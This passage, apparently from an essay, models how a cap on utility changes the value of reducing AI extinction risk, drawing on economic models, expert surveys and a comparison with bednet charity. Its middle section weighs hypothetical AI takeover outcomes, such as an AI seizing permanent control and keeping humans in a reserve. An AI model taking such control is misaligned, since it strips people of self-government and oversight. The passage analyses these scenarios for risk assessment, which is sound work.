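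The two caps also have different implications for how much worse extinction is than many separate deaths. In Jones's models, the death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. He notes that many people would not regard these as equally bad, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risks. Under a cap on total good, losing a tenth of a very large future would hardly matter, while a 10% chance of extinction would reduce expected utility by a tenth of the difference in utility between survival and extinction.

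### How close to the ceiling people already are

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much less tolerance for risk than Jones does. They compare growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and 30% with one, and discount the future at 3% a year. At their preferred value of g, 1.5, society should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction is certain to follow eventually, society should accept the faster growth only when extinction is at least 196 years away.

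Most of the gap comes from the constant, which Growiec and Prettner choose so that utility is zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With g = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. The next table uses their growth and discount rates, and also shows the result if a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

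| g | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Jones's calibration has a different problem when applied to the whole world. With g = 2, utility is zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and the formula would count their lives as worse than death. Lowering the zero point to a tenth of that level would solve much of this problem, but it would make a year of an average American's life worth 69 years of consumption instead of six. The formula cannot easily fit both the value Americans put on their safety and the judgment that poor people's lives are worth living.

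The result that a higher g lowers the acceptable risk is therefore much better supported than any particular percentage. Growiec and Prettner also caution that g in this formula determines how willing people are to shift consumption between earlier and later years, and it is not obvious that the same number should determine how humanity treats the risk of its own extinction. They add that the decision may be made by a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to take risks.

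### When waiting is an option

Jones's second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds growth without AI and pauses that allow safety to improve to Jones's work. Both weaken the case for accepting high risks.

The next table shows how much waiting can matter if a ten-year delay would remove the risk entirely. It uses Jones's second model, with 10% growth after AI arrives and 2% before. The last column gives the risk above which society should wait.

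| Case | Largest acceptable risk if the alternative is never | Largest acceptable risk if the alternative is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1, same lifespans | 36% | 7% |
| g = 1, longer lives | 59% | 10% |
| g = 2, same lifespans | 5% | 2% |
| g = 2, longer lives | 29% | 6% |

If a ten-year delay would eliminate the risk, the prospect of longer lives does not justify taking enormous risks, because most of the gain is still available after the delay. The cap on utility also matters less in this case. However, a delay that removed only part of the risk would be worth less, and some people would die during any delay. Bostrom models gradual safety progress and usually finds that the best delay is at most a few years, except when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

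The loss from delay may also be smaller than these comparisons suggest. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. In one scenario, such a policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This result depends on safety research being productive enough, and nobody knows whether it is. Gan does not put the two figures in a common unit, but a loss of that size would be small compared with the benefit of such a cut in the risk of death, whether g is 1 or 2.

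Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticize models in which halting technological progress carries no risk. If dangerous technologies already exist, further progress can reduce the total risk by producing solutions sooner or by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. The second effect follows from capped consumption utility, since a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer.

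In Jones's second model, ending a background extinction risk of 0.5% a year would have the same effect as cutting the death rate by that amount, and so could justify a large one-time risk from AI. Growiec and Prettner doubt that AI offers a benefit this large. They think the background risk is several orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from misaligned AI, and that AI could make other dangers worse.

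### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should pay to make AI safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. This argument does not depend on counting future generations or capping utility. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes.

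Jones's model uses g = 2 and a single extinction risk ten years from now. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in about two thirds.

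The baseline result does not seem to pass its own cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk in the model from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the remaining life at stake at about 120 years of consumption after discounting, so a cut of a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years. The calculation appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the consumption lost in one year.

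If we count the cost in all ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile for purely selfish reasons once the risk is above about 2.4%. Society should spend 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%, which is the figure Jones gives for a risk of 1%.

A modest concern for future people also makes spending worthwhile at lower risks. Jones finds that if society values one future generation as large as the present one, spending should rise to 29.5% of GDP. With the cost counted in all ten years, the figure is about 5%, still at a risk of only 1%.

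The ceiling on consumption utility has little effect on these results, which depend mainly on the value of life, the size of the risk and how effectively money reduces it. With g = 2, very high spending is slightly less worthwhile, because each further cut in consumption lowers utility by more than the last.

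## Where extinction caused by AI falls on the curve

In the economic models, an AI catastrophe kills everyone and leaves nothing of value afterwards. But an AI takeover could end in several other ways. If total good has a low cap, these endings rank very differently than they would if good were simply added up without limit, because even a modest amount of good brings the total close to the cap.

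### What an AI catastrophe leaves behind

An AI could take permanent control and keep some humans alive, and AI systems could continue intelligent life from Earth after humans die out. As Forethought points out, human extinction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives extinction a score of 0, which fits only if humans have no morally valuable successor.

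The next table places five outcomes on the S-shaped curve V/(|V| + k), which equals V/(V + k) when the total V is positive. As before, k and the good in human history are both 10^10 long happy lives, and a future under human control adds 10^17. In the second row, an AI keeps a million people at a time in good conditions for a billion years. In the third, AI successors create a millionth as much good as our descendants would have. The last two columns compare each loss with the loss from an empty Earth.

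| Outcome | Good still to come | Utility | Loss, no cap | Loss, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | 10^17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans live on in a reserve | 10^13 | 0.999 | 99.99% | 0.2% |
| AI successors with some value | 10^11 | 0.92 | 99.9999% | 17% |
| Empty Earth, or AI without value | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Suffering as large as the good future | −10^17 | −1 | 200% | 400% |

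Forethought describes the future with the human reserve as having almost no value, which is right if value adds up without limit. If k is 10^10, however, humanity loses almost nothing by permanently losing control, as long as the AI looks after a million people. Many people will take this as a reason to reject such a low cap.

A defender could reply that life in a reserve is worse than life in a free society, but this would matter only if each life in the reserve were worth very little. Even if each contained only a thousandth as much good as a long happy life, the reserve would recover a third of the loss. A more promising reply uses Temkin's capped model, in which each ideal can add only so much to the goodness of an outcome. If self-government is a separate ideal with its own share of the scale, no amount of comfort can make up for losing it.

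Whether AI successors would have any value depends on unsettled questions about consciousness and well-being. Forethought notes that digital beings might run only long enough to finish a task, or exist in constant bliss without knowledge or friendship. The second kind of existence would have great value according to some theories and hardly any according to others. On views that give special importance to human values, a world run by digital beings could lose nearly everything worthwhile, even if those beings are content.

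With a low cap, such doubts matter less if the successors are numerous. A civilization with the resources for Bostrom's 10^52 lives could reach the third row by achieving one part in 10^41 of the good possible. An AI that was indifferent to well-being might do that if a few of its processes happened to be conscious and happy. It might equally create suffering by accident. If the net result were −10^11 lives instead of 10^11, utility would be −0.9 instead of 0.92. As in the scale-tipping problem, the value of an AI takeover under a low cap therefore depends heavily on side effects that nobody can predict.

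The same problem affects futures in which an AI divides resources with humans. Forethought argues that, under a cap, putting a significant share of resources to good uses brings a future close to the best possible only if nobody uses the rest to produce bad things. An equal amount of suffering among the AI's digital workers would cancel out the value of a human reserve with 10^13 good lives.

Nobody knows which outcome would follow a takeover, so we have to average over them. Suppose a catastrophe has a 45% chance of leaving nothing of value, a 30% chance of leaving the reserve and a 25% chance of leaving the valuable successors. The expected loss is then 49% of the loss from an empty Earth. If we move five percentage points from the empty Earth to the suffering outcome, the figure rises to 64%, and the 5% chance of suffering accounts for nearly a third of it.

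These averages have little effect on the comparison with saving lives today. In the worked case, where a project cuts a 10% risk by 0.01 percentage points, the cut was worth 20 million present lives. With the first mix of outcomes it is worth about 22 million, and with the second about 32 million. Good successors make the catastrophe less bad, but they also mean that saving a life today adds less value, because that life then belongs to a world near the ceiling. On the exponential curve, the two effects cancel exactly, and the cut is worth 10 million lives for any mix.

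### What would fill the space instead

So far we have assumed that if humanity goes extinct, our region of space stays empty. If aliens would eventually settle it in our absence, extinction loses only the difference in value between their future and ours. Suppose they would create 10^16 good lives there, a tenth of what humanity would. If value is unbounded, this reduces the loss from extinction by a tenth. If value is instead bounded by V/(V + k), with k = 10^10, the loss falls from half of the scale to about a millionth of it.

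The loss is tiny on this scale, but saving one life today is worth even less. The reduction in risk is therefore worth about as much as saving 8 trillion lives today, close to the 9 trillion it would be worth without a cap. Aliens who are certain to come have the same effect as a large background. On the exponential curve, the reduction in risk is worth 10 million lives, as in every other case.

If the aliens would do as well as our own descendants, the only loss from extinction would be the lives of the 8 billion people now alive. A 0.01-point cut would then be worth 800,000 lives, with or without a cap. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the same money spent on bednets would save 2.5 million. But this result requires near-certainty that good replacements will come. With even a 1% chance that nobody comes, the cut is again worth 20 million lives on V/(V + k), because the answer depends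 almost entirely on the case in which the region stays empty.

Other causes of extinction, such as a pandemic, would leave the region available to whoever came next, but an AI might spread outwards and prevent anyone else from using it. The aliens' future would then depend on whether we kept control of AI, so it would no longer be background value.

Suppose that aliens would create 10^17 good lives in places that a valueless AI could reach, and that humanity would leave them alone. Without a cap on utility, the AI catastrophe is twice as bad as the pandemic, because it destroys the aliens' future as well as humanity's. With the bounded function V/(V + k), and nothing else of value in the universe, it is ten million times as bad, because the aliens would still bring utility close to the cap after the pandemic, while only the value of past human history would remain after the AI takeover.

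However, Tarsney and Thomas expect at least 99% of independently evolved life to be beyond our reach, and it would also be beyond the reach of any AI we build. If 10^19 good lives are safe in distant galaxies, the AI catastrophe is again only about twice as bad as the pandemic on the capped scale.

The result is stranger if the cap applies to the difference humanity makes, compared with a universe in which it never existed. If a pandemic caused human extinction, that difference would be the good in human history, with a utility of 0.5. If an AI destroyed 10^17 good alien lives, the difference would be hugely negative, with a utility of almost −1. On this view, building the AI would be about as bad as filling space with suffering.

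All these comparisons change if humans would also displace the aliens, or if the aliens would create more suffering than happiness. In the second case, an AI that stopped the aliens might prevent more harm than it caused.

### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Published estimates rarely separate these outcomes. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, explains that this was one of four differently worded questions about such outcomes. The median was 10% for one version and 5% for the others.

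People who choose to attend a debate on the subject can hold very different views. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's answers to an adapted version of the question averaged 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

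The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026. The forecasts are the panel's median probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of all people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

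| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each of these figures should be at least as high as the same expert's probability that AI kills everyone within five years. But they set no upper limit on the probability of a gradual extinction, or of a takeover that leaves most people alive. They also include catastrophes from which humanity recovers, and these hardly matter on a capped scale if a long future follows.

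In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used an even lower threshold, counting as a catastrophe anything that caused more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. In late 2025, they consulted 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody took further action. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five. These probabilities are little help in estimating the risk of extinction, because they include catastrophes far less severe.

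Some prominent researchers have estimated the chance of extinction itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader category than extinction.

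Axios adds that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. These people are not a random sample either. Still, their estimates and the researchers' median are all within a factor of five of each other, and none is tiny.

The wording of survey questions matters more on a capped scale than on an uncapped one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it without better alignment, and thinks most people could then die. If a million survivors lived well for a billion years, this would be a very small loss on a capped scale with k at 10^10. If the survivors died out, the outcome would be as bad as an empty Earth. The 2023 survey question combines both outcomes in one probability.

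### The whole risk and one project's share of it

A cap on utility is supposed to stop minute chances of vast prizes from controlling our decisions, but a 10% risk of extinction is not minute. If the world's governments could halve that risk, this would be worth as much as saving 20 billion people on V/(V + k), or 7 billion on the exponential curve, assuming that human history is the only background and k is 10^10. Only about 8 billion people are alive today, so no programme that saves lives now could match this on the first curve, and one would have to save most of the world's population to match it on the second.

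A single donor's effect is much smaller, but this counts against AI safety only if the cap applies to the difference the donor makes.

The surveys measure only the total risk, and a high total does not show that spending can reduce it. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the effect of spending is an estimate, but the ranking of projects depends on it far more than on whether the total risk is 5% or 20%.

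With a cap on utility, the total risk may hardly affect the ranking. Suppose a project removes a thousandth of the risk, whatever the risk is. Without a cap, the project is worth ten times as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. On both capped curves, it is worth the same number of present lives at either risk, because a higher risk also makes saving a life today more valuable. If k is 10^10, the project is worth 20 million present lives on V/(V + k) and 10 million on the exponential curve.

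If the project instead reduces the risk by a fixed 0.01 percentage points, a higher total risk makes it less valuable compared with bednets. On the exponential curve, AI safety falls behind bednets once the total risk exceeds 40%. Someone who agreed with the Harvard audience's average would then choose bednets. This conclusion is hard to believe, and it comes from the model's odd implication that saving lives matters mainly if humanity is about to die out.

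The risk in these formulas must also include every cause of extinction, since a life saved today counts for more if humanity dies out soon, whatever the cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of one related to AI at 10%. If we treat these as probabilities of extinction, using 15% instead of 10% lowers the value of the fixed cut on V/(V + k) from 20 million present lives to 13 million.

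### Verdicts for each scale and background

The next table assumes that an AI catastrophe leaves an empty Earth, and that survival leads to a solar-system civilization of 100 billion people at a time for five billion years. If each person lives for a century, this future contains 5 × 10^18 lives. The table uses three values for k, the scale of the cap. They are 10^10, which is close to the amount of good in human history, 5 × 10^18, which matches the solar-system civilization, and 10^30, which represents a cosmic scale.

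A large background contains 10^21 good lives. An uncertain background has a 1% chance of containing only human history and a 99% chance of containing 10^21 good lives. Extinction leaves the world on the steep part of the curve if the remaining good is far below k, on the bend if it is close to k, and on the flat part if it is far above k. The last two columns show how many present lives a 0.01-point cut in a 10% risk is worth. AI safety outranks bednets if that number is above 2.5 million.

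| Scale of cap | Background | Where extinction leaves the world | V/(V + k) | 1 − exp(−V/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near today's history | None | Bend | 20 million | 10 million |
| Near today's history | Large | Flat | 500 trillion | 10 million |
| Near today's history | Uncertain | Flat, or the bend if there is only human history | 20 million | 10 million |
| Near a solar-system civilization | None | Steep | 770 trillion | 730 trillion |
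| Near a solar-system civilization | Large | Flat | 500 trillion | 730 trillion |
| Near a solar-system civilization | Uncertain | Flat, or steep if there is only human history | 770 trillion | 730 trillion |
| Cosmic | None | Steep | 500 trillion | 500 trillion |
| Cosmic | Large | Steep | 500 trillion | 500 trillion |
| Cosmic | Uncertain | Steep | 500 trillion | 500 trillion |

Without a cap, the figure is 500 trillion. Reducing AI risk outranks bednets in every row, but the margin varies greatly. With k near history to date, it is usually only eight to one on the first curve and four to one on the second. With a higher cap, it is at least 200 million to one. A cap near the solar-system civilization even raises the value of reducing AI risk, because it lowers the value of lives saved today if a long future follows.

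The narrow verdicts depend on the estimated cost of reducing the risk. If AI safety is a tenth as effective as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, bednets are the better choice in all three low-cap rows on the exponential curve, and in two of them on V/(V + k). AI safety is also the worse choice in those rows if donors can find a way to save lives at a tenth of the cost of bednets. Neither change alters the verdict in the other six rows.

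The way the cap is applied can also reverse a narrow verdict. If it limits the difference one donor makes, bednets are the better choice when k is near the value of history to date, whatever the background. When k is near the value of the solar-system civilization, reducing the risk is still worth 250 trillion lives. On the exponential curve, bednets are also the better choice if k is below 2.5 billion.

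Exempting benefits to present people from the cap has a similar effect. The two causes are then about equally good if k is near the value of history to date and there is no other background value. If the background is large or uncertain and each present life keeps the same fixed weight, bednets are better.

The wide margins in the other rows depend on humanity becoming much safer after the dangerous period, so anyone who relies on them needs some reason to expect lasting safety. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% in every century, as in one of Thorstad's models, the cut in risk is worth only about 5 million lives under a high cap and between 3 and 5 million under a low one. AI safety then comes out ahead by two to one at most, and a moderate error in its estimated cost would reverse the result in any row.

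If we could be sure that our successors would do as well as our descendants, the ranking in every row would reverse. The only loss would be the people alive at the time, and the cut would be worth 800,000 lives. But a little doubt restores the original ranking. On V/(V + k), with k near today's history, human history as the only background and a 99.9% chance of equally good successors, the cut is still worth 20 million present lives. With a higher cap, AI safety stays ahead even if the chance that the successors have no value is only a few in a billion.

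Suffering can affect whether an outcome has positive or negative value, as well as how much. Views with a low upper bound on utility and no lower bound can rank extinction above survival. On these views, work on AI risk would be worthwhile only if it made vast suffering less likely, for instance by preventing a takeover by an AI that would cause it.
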